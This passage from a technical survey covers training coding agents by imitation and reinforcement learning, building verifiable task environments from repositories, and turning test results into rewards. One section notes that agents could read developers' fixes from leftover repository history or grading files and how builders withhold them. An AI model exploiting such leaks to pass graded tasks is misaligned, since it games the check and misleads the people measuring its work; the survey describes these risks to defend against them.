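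"Reinforcement learning alone" also needs qualifying, because Qwen3-32B could already operate the tools well enough to solve 23% of the tasks before this training. Golubev and colleagues' model started at 11%, largely because it garbled its commands, and they began with imitation. The survey's claim that imitation must come first fits a model that can't yet use the harness, but not Qwen3-32B or the 9-billion-parameter model that *Agent Lightning v1.0* improved from 41.8% without imitation.

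*SERA*, from January 2026, makes the case for stopping at imitation. Its data needs no tests. The teacher gets a random function from a repository and a vague prompt that something is wrong with it, makes some change, and then writes up that change as a pull request. In a second run, the teacher sees only the write-up and tries to reproduce the change. The overlap between the two patches measures how well it succeeded:

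r = (lines of the first patch that reappear in the second) / (lines of the first patch)

With GLM-4.6 (357 billion parameters) as its teacher, the student scored 49.5% when limited to 32,000 tokens of history and 54.2% with 64,000. The team estimates that overtaking earlier fully open agents costs about $2,000, or 40 GPU-days, compared with the 384 GPU-days that DeepSWE-Preview took.

The headline claim that SERA is 26 times cheaper than reinforcement learning is based on only one other agent, SkyRL-Agent, and the cost of matching it is estimated from a curve fitted to SERA's own results. The comparison also leaves out the cost of training the teacher, GLM-4.6, which scores 60.8% on the same benchmark. The team acknowledges that a student can exceed its teacher only modestly.

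In SERA's experiments, students trained on up to 7,400 runs did about equally well whether the team required a perfect overlap, a partial one or none, and the team trained the final agent on runs with no overlap filter. The team concludes that strict verification brings no benefit at this scale. That is a little strong, since the test for a difference between thresholds gave p = 0.066 on few training runs, so a modest effect is still possible. The team suggests that verification and reinforcement learning may start to matter once a model has absorbed the general skills it can learn from unverified runs.

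Removing the teacher's reasoning from the runs and leaving only its commands had a much larger effect. The score fell from 41.0% to 23.0%, slightly below the 24.4% that SERA lists for Qwen3-32B with no further training. The 23.0% comes from a single training run, but the drop from 41.0% is far larger than the usual noise. The result fits Zhuo and Liu's point that a list of commands leaves out why the agent chose them.

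### Choosing better runs than "it passed"

Slinko, Zavidnyi and colleagues (2026), in *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning*, measured how much the pass filter contributes. Their student was Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, and they drew on 5,000 passing and 5,000 failing runs:

| Runs imitated | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|
| None | 7.0% |
| 5,000 failing | 28.5% |
| All 10,000 | 28.5% |
| 5,000 passing | 30.9% |
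| All 10,000, without the harmful steps of failing runs | 32.2% |

Imitating only failing runs brought most of the improvement. Keeping only passing runs added 2.4 points over imitating everything. Step Rejection Fine-Tuning, the paper's own method, added 3.7 points over the same baseline. Claude Sonnet 4 reads each failing run and labels the steps that set the work back. Training sets the loss to zero on those steps but leaves them in the history, so the student learns what the teacher did after a mistake without learning to make the mistake.

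This works even though the critic is poor. On 444 steps that people had labelled, it was right 58.6% of the time and found only 28% of the harmful ones. It was told to imagine the shortest correct path and compare each step with it, but debugging lacks that kind of standard. Applying the critic's labels to the passing runs as well lowered the score to 29.4%, perhaps because the critic removed too many useful detours. The method left pass@7 at 45.8%, the same as for passing runs alone, so the student became more reliable without solving a wider range of tasks.

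*From Patches to Trajectories*, from May 2026, uses information that the pass filter throws away, namely the developer's own patch. The patch implies what a solver had to find out. In the date parser example, a developer who wrote `if not text.strip()` must have known which file holds the function, that splitting blank text yields no pieces, and that a string of spaces counts as blank. The method first has language models turn each patch into a graph of such facts and milestones, with a median of 18 per task, ordered by what depends on what. It then builds a run in segments of ten steps:

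1. A teacher that can't see the patch proposes several continuations.
2. The method may rewrite one step in a continuation so that it uncovers a fact that is now within reach.
3. A check rejects the rewritten step if it mentions a file or function that has not yet appeared in the run, or draws a conclusion that the run does not support.
4. The method picks the shortest continuation that makes enough progress through the graph, keeps its first half, and repeats.

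Finished runs still have to pass the tests. With Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct as the student, ordinary rejection fine-tuning reached 39.6% and this method reached 50.4%. When the two training sets were the same size, the gain was only 2.8 points, so most of the 10.8-point improvement came from having more runs, including runs on hard tasks where the unaided teacher had failed. Using the same computation for four times as many ordinary teacher runs did not close the gap. Without the check in step 3, the score fell to 43.2%, which suggests that students readily learn to guess when trained on runs that were secretly steered by the answer.

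Both methods rely on language models to judge steps. *Quality, Not Just Outcome* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tries to avoid this by scoring how a run unfolds from its log. A run scores well if the agent's next commands match its stated intentions, its search narrows, it changes approach after an error, and its first successful edit comes between 20% and 50% of the way through. In one example, two runs passed the same task, but one took 36 steps while the other took 73 and repeatedly had to interrupt stalled processes.

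Li and colleagues scored 155,144 passing runs and trained the same model on different sets of 1,024. The model started at 24.4% on SWE-bench Verified. Training on the highest-scoring runs raised this to 27.6%, random runs raised it only to 24.8%, and the lowest-scoring runs lowered it to 21.8%. Training on the shortest runs gave 24.2%, so length did not explain the gain. A GPT-4o judge chose slightly better runs (28.4%), but judging the 38,382 candidates would cost about $2,750, while scoring the logs costs less than a dollar.

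These differences are small for an experiment with one training run per condition. Across 78 conditions in SERA, the median standard deviation between random seeds was 1.2 points, so the 2.8-point gap between the best-scoring and random runs is suggestive but not conclusive. The starting point is also low, as SERA lists what appears to be the same model at 45.0% in a different setup.

### New ability or better odds

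A student model can learn skills it lacks by imitating a teacher that has them. Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning can add skills that no teacher supplied or only makes the model do more often what it could already do occasionally.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning using pass@k, which counts a problem as solved if any of k attempts succeeds. The trained models solved more problems with one attempt, but the original models solved more with tens or hundreds of attempts, in mathematics, single-answer programming and visual reasoning. On one mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter model with 128 attempts solved about 9% more of the problems before training than after it. Lucky guesses do not seem to explain this, since 24 of the 25 hardest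 grade-school problems that the original model could solve had at least one solution with sound reasoning.

Training can raise pass@1 while lowering pass@256. Suppose a model passes task A in 5% of attempts and task B in 1%, and training raises A to 60% but lowers B to zero. Averaged over both tasks, pass@1 rises from 3% to 30%, while pass@256 falls from 96% to 50%. B can decline because its successes are so rare. Eight attempts at B have a 92% chance of all failing, so training usually doesn't reward the approach that works, while updates from other tasks make that approach less likely.

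Yue and colleagues also found that imitating a stronger teacher did extend the range of problems a model could solve. They did not test agents that act over many turns, but they suggest such interaction as one way reinforcement learning might overcome the limit they observed.

*SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) tested how a model copes when the rules change. In one task, the model combines four playing cards to make 24. The jack, queen and king all count as 10 during training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. Reinforcement learning raised success under the new rule from 11.5% to 15.0%, while further imitation lowered it to 3.4%. In a navigation task, the model trained with compass directions and then had to use "left" and "right". Its accuracy per step rose from 80.8% to 91.8% with reinforcement learning and fell to 1.3% with imitation. Both papers can be right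 despite their apparent disagreement, because they measured different things, and a model can carry a skill over to new rules without gaining any skill it lacked before.

SERA describes a similar weakness in coding agents. Its student model learned from runs in the SWE-agent harness, and even slight differences in how another harness formatted its tools degraded performance. The agent could get stuck repeatedly checking an edit it had already made correctly.

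In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) repeated the pass@k comparison with an agent that answers questions by searching. On questions where the second search depends on the result of the first, the original model solved 77 of 100 within 64 attempts. After reinforcement learning it solved 81, and after imitation on the same 200 training problems it solved 73. The advantage of reinforcement learning over the original model grew with more attempts, the reverse of what Yue and colleagues had found.

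The numbers are small. Reinforcement learning gained five questions and lost one, which would happen by chance about one time in five if it had no effect. The evidence that it beats imitation is stronger, since only the rewarded agent solved nine of the questions and only the imitator solved one. But the imitator learned from runs that the researchers constructed from annotations rather than from a capable teacher's runs. Zhai and colleagues also find that training mainly shifted the agent towards strategies it already used, which is similar to Yue and colleagues' explanation. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that training on a planned sequence of tasks can also extend a model's abilities beyond those of its base model.

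It is still unclear whether reinforcement learning teaches coding agents to solve new kinds of task or mostly improves their odds on tasks they could already solve occasionally. DeepSWE-Preview solves 71.0% of tasks within 16 attempts. A matching figure for Qwen3-32B before training would help settle the question, but Together AI gives none. Someone who runs an agent once per issue benefits from better odds either way, but the answer matters to a developer whose model never solves a certain kind of task. If reinforcement learning mostly improves the odds, more training on the same tasks will not help, and that developer needs a teacher, easier intermediate tasks or a stronger base model.

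### When to imitate and when to stop

A developer can find out whether a warm start is needed by running the untrained model in the intended harness, with perhaps eight attempts at each of a few hundred training tasks. The number to look at is the share of tasks with mixed results, since only those give the update anything to compare. If each attempt at a task passes with probability p, the chance of a mixed result in eight attempts is:

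1 − p^8 − (1 − p)^8

This comes to 8% when p is 1%, 34% when p is 5% and 88% when p is 23%. The average pass rate is insufficient by itself, since an average of 23% could also mean that the model always solves some tasks and never solves the rest.

If the model passes some attempts and fails others on most tasks, reinforcement learning can start at once, as it did for DeepSWE-Preview. If few tasks give such mixed results, the failed runs should show why. A model that garbles its commands needs only enough imitation to fix the format, and it can learn this from its own passing runs. Chu and colleagues likewise found that their model needed imitation to stabilise its output format before reinforcement learning could help. A model that uses the tools properly but investigates badly gains more from imitating a teacher's runs, provided that they include the teacher's reasoning. For a model that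 already works well as an agent, training on another thousand ordinary passing runs may add nothing, as Li and colleagues found.

None of these experiments varied the length of the warm start and then ran reinforcement learning from each version, so the right length has to be found by trial. One sensible procedure is to save the model at several points during imitation, run reinforcement learning briefly from each, and continue with whichever scores best afterwards. Choosing by the score before reinforcement learning would be a mistake, because the models that had imitated Claude initially scored far higher than plain Qwen3-32B but, unlike it, failed to improve.

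Several signs suggest that imitation has gone on too long:

- The loss on held-out recordings keeps falling, but the share of tasks solved does not rise.
- Attempts at the same task become nearly identical, so pass@8 sinks towards pass@1 and fewer tasks give mixed results.
- The model solves fewer tasks in many attempts than it did before imitation.
- Renaming a tool or changing the layout of its output causes a sharp drop in the score.

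Each comparison needs repeated runs, because Slinko and colleagues saw two evaluations of the same model differ by up to 4.8 points. A flat score during reinforcement learning is weaker evidence, since the tasks may be the cause. Together AI saw little improvement when it trained on two other collections of tasks, in which every attempt at a task often failed.

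## Building the environments for practice

Outcome training needs thousands of tasks that a program can grade. Public repositories hold millions of past changes, but very few can be turned into tasks that still run. *SWE-rebench V2* started from 29.5 million pull requests and ended with 32,079 tasks, or one for every 920 pull requests. Fewer than a third of the pull requests changed any tests, and fewer than a tenth of those that did also named an issue they resolved. A further selection of repositories left 584,000 candidates, but only 41,000 of them installed correctly and had at least one fail-to-pass test.

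### From a merged change to a task

Suppose a developer has fixed the date parser with a pull request that contains the new check and the four new tests. Turning it into an environment takes seven steps:

1. Copy the repository as it stood just before the pull request.
2. Split the pull request into a solution patch (the new check) and a test patch (the four new tests).
3. Take the user's issue as the task description.
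4. Install the library and everything it depends on in a container, an isolated system with its own files.
5. Run the tests on the old code and confirm that the four new ones fail.
6. Apply the solution patch and confirm that all 64 tests pass.
7. Remove the new tests and anything else that gives away the fix.

In *SWE-rebench*, Badertdinov, Golubev and colleagues (2025) automated this for Python. They began with about 450,000 pull requests linked to issues and kept merged ones that resolved a single issue, changed both code and tests, and modified at most 15 files. That left 153,400 candidates, which yielded 21,336 tasks.

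Installation is the hardest step to automate, since old projects depend on old versions of other software and their instructions are often incomplete. For SWE-rebench, a language model read files such as the README, wrote an installation recipe and revised the recipe when installation failed. This process produced a working recipe for at least one task in 31% of the repositories.

*SWE-rebench V2* used an agent to install each repository, because an agent can run commands and react to errors. On 103 tasks with known working setups, the agent found the right setup 27.1% of the time, compared with 12.1% for a fixed sequence of model calls. Given ten tries, the agent succeeded on 62.7% of the tasks. The team still allowed only one try per repository in the full run, to save money. The model calls for 21,692 repositories cost about $1,900. The larger expense was probably the 26,400 hours of machine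 time for building containers. The finished environments take up about 29 terabytes.

*SWE-Universe* (Chen, Zhang et al., 2026) had an agent write the verifier as well, as a script that must fail on the old code and pass on the fixed code. The agent can switch between the two versions, try its script on each and revise it, which raised the success rate on a held-out set from 82.6% to 94%. However, a script can tell the two versions apart without running the project. For the date parser, it could search the file for `text.strip()`, but it would then reject a correct patch that splits the text first and returns `None` if there are no pieces. During building, a language model therefore reads each script and rejects any that only inspect the source. With Claude Opus 4.5 as the builder, 85.0% of attempts produced a script that told the two versions apart, but only 77.8% produced one that also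 ran the code.

The last step is easy to get wrong because a repository includes its own history. If the copy contains commits made after the issue, the agent can print the developer's fix with one command. Compiled files, caches and installed copies of the library can also contain the fix. *Scaling Agentic RL*, a July 2026 post by the AI infrastructure company Prime Intellect about pooling existing task collections, names two collections whose containers left grading files where the agent could read them. The company now withholds these files until scoring. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on an open-weight model with 501 billion parameters, describes a stricter setup. Reflection deletes the later history and grades the patch in a separate container, so the agent's other changes don't carry over.

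Training tasks must also differ from the benchmark tasks used to measure progress. Together AI excluded every training task whose repository appears in SWE-bench Verified. Reflection compared the text of tasks and removed close matches. This method catches copies but can miss paraphrases.

### Where the tasks come from

Mined issues are the most realistic source, because a user wrote the description and the project's developers wrote the fix and the tests. *Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym* (Pan, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced SWE-Gym, the first collection built for training agents, with 2,438 Python tasks. People configured its environments by hand, which limited its size.

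*SWE-Universe* is over 300 times larger. Chen and colleagues filtered 33.3 million pull requests to about a million and built environments from about three quarters of those linked to issues, whereas *SWE-rebench V2* kept 7% of its candidates at the comparable stage. The difference is probably partly because Chen and colleagues' agent worked on each pull request separately and could write a new test when the developers' tests were hard to run. The *SWE-rebench V2* team worked out one setup per repository and reused it for every task there. Chen and colleagues still found the usual defects of ambiguous descriptions, unsuitable containers and tests that did not match the task.

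Most code changes have no issue attached, so R2E-Gym builds tasks from commits (recorded changes) instead. A model writes each task's description and can also generate tests. *R2E-Gym* (2025) contrasts this with SWE-Gym, which relies on issues and tests that people wrote. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar pipeline that reduced about 236,000 commits to between 30,000 and 60,000 tasks.

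A model that writes a task description after seeing the patch may reveal too much about the fix. *SWE-rebench V2* measured this on 509 descriptions it generated from pull requests. A model rated 23% as containing implementation details missing from the reference version, and 2.4% as giving away the solution outright. A user who reports a crash rarely knows which function to change, so even a partial hint can spare the agent the search that makes the original task hard.

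SWE-smith creates bugs by changing working code and keeping the changes that make existing tests fail. One installed repository can supply many tasks this way, so each one takes little extra setup. But the bugs that users report are usually ones that the project's tests missed, and SWE-smith would discard those. For example, it could not have produced the date parser task from the original library, because none of the library's 60 tests covered blank text. It could do so only by deleting the new check from the fixed version, after the four new tests had been added.

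*CodeMidas* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2026) builds environments from source code alone, without an issue, commit or existing tests. An agent picks a working feature, deletes its code and describes what the feature did. For the date library, the agent might empty `parse_date` and specify which texts the function accepts and what it returns for each. Another agent runs the original code on various inputs and records the results as tests. It then removes any check that the description does not support. For example, a test may require a certain type of error but not its exact wording.

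| Collection | Starting point | Who wrote the description | Who wrote the tests | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Gym | Fix for an issue | Users | Developers | 2,438 |
| SWE-rebench | Fix for an issue | Users | Developers | 21,336 |
| SWE-rebench V2 | Fix for an issue | Users | Developers | 32,079 |
| SWE-Universe | Mostly fixes for issues | Mostly users | Developers or a model | 807,693 |
| R2E-Gym | Commit | A model | Developers or a model | 4,578 in the curated subset |
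| SWE-smith | Planted bug | A model | Developers | 83,519 in Prime Intellect's pool |
| CodeMidas | Working feature | A model | A model | 5,545 |

CodeMidas tasks are larger than most mined tasks. The median reference solution changes 142 lines, compared with 34 in *SWE-rebench V2*, and two thirds of the solutions change at least two source files. However, the agent gets a precise specification and rebuilds missing code, so it never has to work out why existing code misbehaves. Because the tests use the original code's behaviour as the standard, an unnoticed bug in that code could also become required behaviour.

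Experts can also write tasks by hand. The benchmark Terminal-Bench 2 has just 89 tasks, with human-written solutions. Reflection bought tasks from vendors and found them difficult and high-quality but expensive, so it relied heavily on its own pipelines, including one that deletes features much as CodeMidas does.

An agent can also set its own tasks. In self-play SWE-RL, a method from December 2025, one model plants bugs in a repository and learns to repair them. Tests, rather than a written issue, specify each bug. The method requires only an installed repository, and the bugs can become harder as the model improves. But nothing in the method ensures that the bugs resemble the problems users have.

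### What CodeMidas gained from more and cleaner tasks

Ye and colleagues trained Xiaomi's model MiMo-V2.5 by reinforcement learning on their 5,545 tasks, which came from 3,185 codebases in 23 programming languages. The model's score rose from 10.0% to 21.7% on the 2026 DeepSWE benchmark and from 63.7% to 72.2% on Terminal-Bench v2.1, which covers command-line work. On ProgramBench, where an agent must rebuild whole programs, the share that passed at least 95% of their tests rose from 4.5% to 21.5%. So practice at restoring deleted features also helped with other kinds of work, including repairing reported issues.

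The tasks went through unusually thorough checks. Each task's tests ran in six fresh containers, where they had to fail twice without the feature and pass four times with the original code. One agent then searched the environment for leftover copies of the solution. Another agent attempted the task four times, while a reviewer looked for correct solutions that failed the tests and incorrect ones that passed. Finally, a frontier model attempted each task several times, and Ye and colleagues kept only the tasks that it sometimes passed and sometimes failed.

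To measure what this achieved, they also trained on about 8,000 tasks that had skipped the cleaning and all these checks:

| Training tasks | DeepSWE benchmark | Held-out CodeMidas tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 checked | 17.6% | 41.3% |
| 3,000 checked | 19.1% | 43.2% |
| 5,545 checked | 21.7% | 44.7% |
| About 8,000 unchecked | 17.1% | 40.2% |

Training on a thousand checked tasks worked at least as well as training on eight thousand unchecked ones. The held-out tasks had passed the same checks, which favours the models trained on checked tasks, but the pattern also held on the DeepSWE benchmark. On SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench, training on the full checked set beat training on the unchecked set by only 0.6 points. The unchecked tasks had gone through none of the checks, so the experiment can't show which checks mattered.

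### From 21,336 tasks to 7,249

Golubev and colleagues trained on only about a third of SWE-rebench. Their four filters show what can be wrong with a task even when its reference patch passes the tests.

One filter removed tasks whose tests required names that the agent could not know. Suppose the developer who fixed the date parser had put the new check in a helper function called `is_blank`, and one of the hidden tests imported that function. An agent that wrote the same check inside `parse_date` would fail with an import error. The filter searched each task's records for such errors. *SWE-rebench V2* offers a way to keep these tasks by listing the required names in the description. Claude Opus 4.5 solved 28% of a sample of clean tasks within three attempts, but only 8% of a matched sample with uncorrected defects, such as unguessable names.

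Golubev and colleagues also removed tasks whose changes touched more than seven files or reached 500 lines. These tasks may be valid, but the limit kept the training set easy enough for the model. It also gave the model less practice on large changes.

Another filter, probably the weakest of the four, used a language model to judge whether the issue was clear, the task too complex or the tests flawed. Badertdinov and colleagues trained the model on human ratings and tested it on 413 held-out examples. It agreed with people about clarity 79% of the time, but always giving the more common answer would have scored 80%. For whether the tests were correct, the corresponding figures were 67% and 56%. The later pipeline has three models judge each issue and drops it if any of them rejects it. When the team tried its chosen prompt with one model, 83% of the rejections were right, but the model caught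 only 10% of the unclear issues.

The last filter ran each task's tests 50 times and removed tasks whose results varied. Calls to outside services and small rounding differences caused most of the variation. A few runs can easily miss a rare failure. A test that fails at random in one run out of 20 has an 86% chance of passing three times in a row, but only an 8% chance of passing 50 times. If such a test stays in the training set, about 5% of correct patches for its task get a score of zero.

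A task that works for its builders may also fail elsewhere. Containers fix most of a project's dependencies, but outside services can still change or disappear. Prime Intellect found this when it combined 23 collections into a pool of about 365,000 tasks, 198,000 of them in software engineering and the rest in terminal work or web search. It ran the reference patches in fresh containers, with up to ten retries, and separately checked that tasks did not pass without edits. R2E-Gym's curated subset lost only 56 of its 4,578 tasks, but *SWE-rebench V2* shrank from 32,079 tasks to 6,275.

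That reduction overstates how many of the original tasks were unsound, because Prime Intellect dropped entire languages when many of their containers were broken. The advertised total still includes all 32,079 tasks, so it overstates how many are ready for training.

Hidden tests can reject correct solutions that differ from the reference patch. Rerunning that patch can't reveal the problem, because the developer's own patch fits the developer's tests. To find such tests, reflection has an agent read the task description and the repository. Where the agent suspects ambiguity, it writes a different solution that fits the description and runs the hidden tests on it. If the solution fails, the tests require something the description doesn't mention.

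### Matching difficulty to the model

An agent learns nothing from a task, even a sound one, if all its attempts pass or all fail. In the second stage of their training, Golubev and colleagues removed tasks that the agent already solved about two thirds of the time and tasks it had never solved. Chen and colleagues ran the untrained model first and discarded tasks that were too easy or too hard for it. Across all subjects, including mathematics and web search, Reflection started with several million tasks and kept just under a million for its main run.

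Removing unsolved tasks gets rid of many broken ones, but also some that are merely hard. A model that passes a task in 2% of attempts has an 82% chance of failing ten attempts in a row. The same task might be ideal practice once the model has improved, so it is better to set unsolved tasks aside and test them again later than to delete them. Reflection introduced a harder set of software tasks 83% of the way through its training run. Its model's score on the DeepSWE benchmark rose from 35% shortly before that to 41% at the end, although the extra training may account for some of the gain.

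Difficulty also seems to explain why the developers of DeepSWE-Preview saw little improvement from training on SWE-smith and SWE-Gym, where the agent often failed every attempt at a task. According to Together AI, R2E-Gym had enough tasks at different levels for the agent to move on to harder ones as it improved. This finding comes from one 32-billion-parameter model, so it doesn't establish a general ranking of the collections. Reflection later drew candidate tasks from all three collections for its much larger model, then filtered them for quality and difficulty.

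Reflection lists several reasons a task can look harder than it is, including inaccessible websites, strict memory or time limits, and too little room for the model's text. When every attempt at a task failed, Reflection had models investigate whether the task was difficult, unclear or broken.

### Running hundreds of containers at once

Every attempt needs its own container, since the agent changes files and starts processes. For each update, Together AI's training made eight attempts at each of 64 tasks, which took 512 containers. Several experiments running in parallel used thousands, and Docker, the program that managed them, crashed. The team moved to Kubernetes, which spreads containers over many machines. The team also stored the container images on local disks beforehand, so that machines did not have to download them for every run.

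Reflection worked on a much larger scale, running over 100 million attempts at all kinds of tasks in about four weeks, or roughly 40 per second. It needed more than 20 clusters because one cluster's control system could not create containers fast enough. Containers start sooner because each begins running before its whole image has arrived and fetches the remaining files as it needs them.

Attempts also vary widely in length. In Reflection's run, the median attempt took about 12 minutes, 2% took over an hour, and about one update in five included an attempt of more than six hours. If an update had to wait for 512 attempts to finish, it would almost always wait more than an hour. Reflection therefore keeps updating the model while slow attempts continue, so a single attempt may contain steps from several versions of the model.

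Time limits keep the slowest attempts from holding up training, but they also affect what the agent learns. Together AI allowed five minutes for the tests, compared with 30 in the official SWE-bench evaluation, so a correct patch could score zero if the project's tests were slow. Attempts that took over 20 minutes to generate did not count in training. Reflection set different deadlines for different tasks and discarded attempts that exceeded them. Discarding an attempt is fairer than scoring it zero, but if the deadlines are too tight, the agent gets less practice on long tasks.

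A machine failure must not count as a wrong patch, or training will penalize the agent for an error it didn't make. When the hardware running the model failed, Reflection restarted the affected attempts from the beginning.

Containers need some network access because agents often have to install packages. Unrestricted access could let an agent look up the fix or overload an outside service. Reflection checks each connection against a set of rules and sends package requests to its own copies of the public registries.

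### Training under several harnesses

A model trained in one harness can do worse in another, as SERA's student did when the tools' output had a slightly different format. Training in several harnesses could help, but it requires tasks that do not depend on any particular one. Hugging Face's *Harbor Integration for Training LLMs with Environments* describes Harbor, a format that separates the task, the harness and the system that runs the containers. The same date parser task could then run once with an editing tool and once with only a command line. Prime Intellect divides its environments similarly, so a user can run its tasks in OpenAI's Codex harness by changing one setting.

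The training program still has to record what the model writes inside each harness. One solution, described in a comment on Hugging Face, is to place a proxy between the harness and the model. The proxy intercepts the harness's requests and passes them to the training loop, so the harness can stay as it is.

Chen and colleagues collected 500,000 passing runs under five harnesses, including SWE-agent, OpenHands and Claude Code, and trained a model to imitate them. Its score rose from 50.3% to over 61% on SWE-bench Verified, and from about 31% to over 46% on the multilingual version. They did not train a comparison model on the same number of runs from a single harness, so it is unknown how much the variety of harnesses helped.

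Companies that sell a model and a harness together have a reason to train the model for that harness. Hugging Face's *The Open Source Community is backing OpenEnv for Agentic RL*, from June 2026, attributes some of the improvement in harnesses such as Codex and Claude Code to models trained specifically to use them. The developer of an open-weight model can't know which harness its users will choose, so it has more to gain from training in several.

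## Turning a test suite into a reward

Even in a sound environment, the developer still has to turn the test results, such as the date parser's 64 passes and failures, into a single score. Training makes patches with better scores more likely, so the scoring rule determines which imperfect patches training encourages.

### Four patches under three rules

Suppose the agent submits one of four patches. The first changes nothing. The second is the narrow edit, which fails the new test on a blank string. The third is the careless patch, which fails the old test on "32 May". The fourth is correct.

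| Patch | New tests passed | Old tests passed | All-or-nothing | Plain fraction | Gated fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 0 of 4 | 60 of 60 | 0 | 0.94 | 0 |
| Narrow edit | 3 of 4 | 60 of 60 | 0 | 0.98 | 0.75 |
| Careless patch | 4 of 4 | 59 of 60 | 0 | 0.98 | 0 |
| Correct patch | 4 of 4 | 60 of 60 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

All-or-nothing scoring treats the first three patches alike, so it gives no credit for getting closer.

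The plain fraction of tests passed counts every test equally, so an agent that submits without editing anything gets 60/64, or 0.94, and the careless patch ties with the narrow edit. Giving the new tests more weight is worse, because the careless patch then scores higher than the narrow edit. GenProg's fitness formula, which counts each new test ten times, would give the careless patch 99 points out of 100 and the narrow edit 90.

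The gated fraction gives partial credit for new behaviour but none to a patch that breaks old behaviour:

R = G × (fail-to-pass tests passed) / (all fail-to-pass tests)

G is 1 if every pass-to-pass test passes and 0 otherwise, so an agent can't make up for a regression by adding features. Partial credit lets training compare attempts at a task when none fully succeeds.

The gated fraction counts tests rather than requirements, so the narrow edit gets 0.75 even though it handles only one of the two kinds of blank text. It is also the same as the all-or-nothing reward when a task has a single fail-to-pass test, as 60% of SWE-bench tasks do.

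Partial credit can also favour an agent that never resolves the issue. Suppose one agent always submits the narrow edit, while another submits a correct patch 70% of the time and causes a regression the other 30%. The first averages 0.75 and the second 0.70. All-or-nothing scoring would rank the second agent higher.

Both rules need reliable old tests. If each of the 60 fails at random once in a thousand runs, a correct patch scores zero about 6% of the time.

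### The Surge AI study

In *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026) used the gated fraction to train Kimi K2.7 Code, an open-weight model with a trillion parameters. They work for Surge AI, which sells expert-written training tasks like the ones they used.

The training set had 1,700 tasks, and in 1,000 of them the agent had to change a real repository. An expert wrote each of these requests as a list of requirements, including exact interfaces and what must stay the same, and hidden tests checked the result. In the other 700, the agent had to produce something using the command line. These tasks had no pass-to-pass tests, so the reward was the share of an expert's hidden checks that the result met.

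The model went through the tasks about once, with eight attempts at each and no imitation beforehand. Training adjusted only a small set of added weights and ran on 64 H200 GPUs. Mehta and colleagues then tested the model on six benchmarks that shared no tasks with the training set:

| Benchmark | Tasks | Before | After | Gain in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro | 731 | 60.1% | 64.8% | 4.7 (−0.2 to 9.7) |
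| DeepSWE benchmark | 113 | 31.0% | 43.4% | 12.4 (−0.2 to 24.4) |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 89 | 67.4% | 82.0% | 14.6 (1.8 to 26.8) |
| Terminal-Bench 3 | 74 | 1.4% | 12.1% | 10.7 (2.5 to 20.8) |
| Terminal-Bench 4 | 66 | 0.0% | 7.6% | 7.6 (0.6 to 16.5) |
| SWE-Marathon | 20 | 5.0% | 25.0% | 20.0 (−3.2 to 42.3) |

Three of the intervals include zero, and the largest gain, on SWE-Marathon, comes from solving five tasks instead of one. The pooled evidence is stronger, with an average gain of 7.0 points and an interval of 3.0 to 11.0 when Terminal-Bench 3 and its revision, Terminal-Bench 4, are counted as one benchmark. The "before" figure for DeepSWE comes from the benchmark's public leaderboard. When Mehta and colleagues ran the original model, it scored only 26.5%. Using that score as the baseline would make the gain about 17 points.

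Scores also rose on Terminal-Bench 2.1 and SWE-Marathon, each of which used a harness the model had not trained in. The median run length fell from 150 steps to 98 (35%) on the DeepSWE benchmark and from 102 to 78 (24%) on Terminal-Bench 3.

To see what had changed, Mehta and colleagues compared runs from before and after training on the same tasks. They describe four new habits:

- The trained model implements every requirement. One task listed 20, including that a component should offer two functions as its own methods. The original model defined the functions outside the component and passed 121 of the 137 new tests. The trained model put them in the right place and passed all 137.
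- It tests what the task asks for. In one task, default values had to work in both named and unnamed functions. The original model supported only unnamed functions and tested only those, while the trained model started from the named example in the request.
- It protects existing behaviour. When a task asked for a website whose pages did not shift while loading, the original model deleted two components that it had to preserve. The trained model noted what had to stay before it edited anything.
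- It builds independent checks. On a physics task, the original model wrongly treated a two-dimensional problem as one-dimensional, and its test data rested on the same mistake. The trained model chose a two-dimensional solution, worked out which input would produce it, and used the pair to test its program.

The original model's failed runs were often close to passing. On the DeepSWE benchmark, its median failed run passed 86% of the new tests, and 84% of its failed runs broke nothing. All-or-nothing scoring would give all of these failed runs zero.

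Mehta and colleagues argue that partial credit encouraged completeness and that the gate encouraged care with existing behaviour. This is plausible, but they did not train a second model on the same tasks with all-or-nothing scores, or one on ordinary mined tasks with the gated fraction. The gains could therefore come from the reward, the quality of the tasks, or further reinforcement learning of any kind. The examples also come from tasks that the model newly solved, so they do not show how common the new habits are across all its runs.

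### Scoring a patch without running it

A reward based on tests needs an installed repository, and most pull requests never yield one. Wei, Duchenne and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-RL*, avoided this by comparing the model's patch with the developer's. An answer in the wrong format scores −1. Any other answer gets a text similarity between 0 and 1 from a standard Python tool, which calculates:

similarity = 2 × (matching characters) / (total characters in both texts)

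Wei and colleagues trained Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct to take an issue and the full text of the relevant files and write a patch in one answer. Given the right files and one attempt, the trained model fixed 34.8% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified. A version trained by imitation on the same pull requests fixed 29.6%. The original model fixed 5.4%, largely because only 12.2% of its answers had the right format. The headline score of 41.0% is not comparable with one attempt by an agent, because it comes from writing 500 patches per issue and choosing among them with generated tests.

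Partial credit was essential here. When Wei and colleagues rewarded only exact copies of the developer's patch, the average reward was still close to zero at the end of training, because there are many ways to write a fix.

But code with similar text can behave differently. The developer's check in the date parser is `if not text.strip():`. An agent might write `if not text:`, which catches an empty string but not three spaces. Another might split the text first and then write `if not parts:`, which is correct. Compared with the developer's line, the wrong check scores 0.75 and the correct one about 0.55, so training on this reward would favour the bug.

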